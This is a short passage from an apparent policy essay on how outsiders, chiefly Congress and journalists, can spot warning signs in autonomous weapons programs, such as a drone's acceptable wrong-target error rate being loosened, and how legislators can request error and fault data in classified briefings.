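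The earliest warning is probably an increase in the acceptable error rate, because it can happen before any accident. Suppose a drone program planned to accept one wrong-target error in 1,000 trials, found five, and then approved the drone under a new limit of one in 200. Officials may have had a good reason, such as a sudden attack that left troops without another defense. They should still be able to show who approved the change, what restrictions came with it, and when the old limit will return.

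Outsiders can see only some of this. Members of Congress should receive notice of waivers under the directive on autonomous weapons, and journalists sometimes learn of a paused contract or a failed exercise. Error rates and fault reports are mostly secret, and cuts to the Pentagon's test office have left fewer people with access to them. Legislators can still ask for these numbers in a classified briefing, with mission failures and wrong-target errors counted separately.
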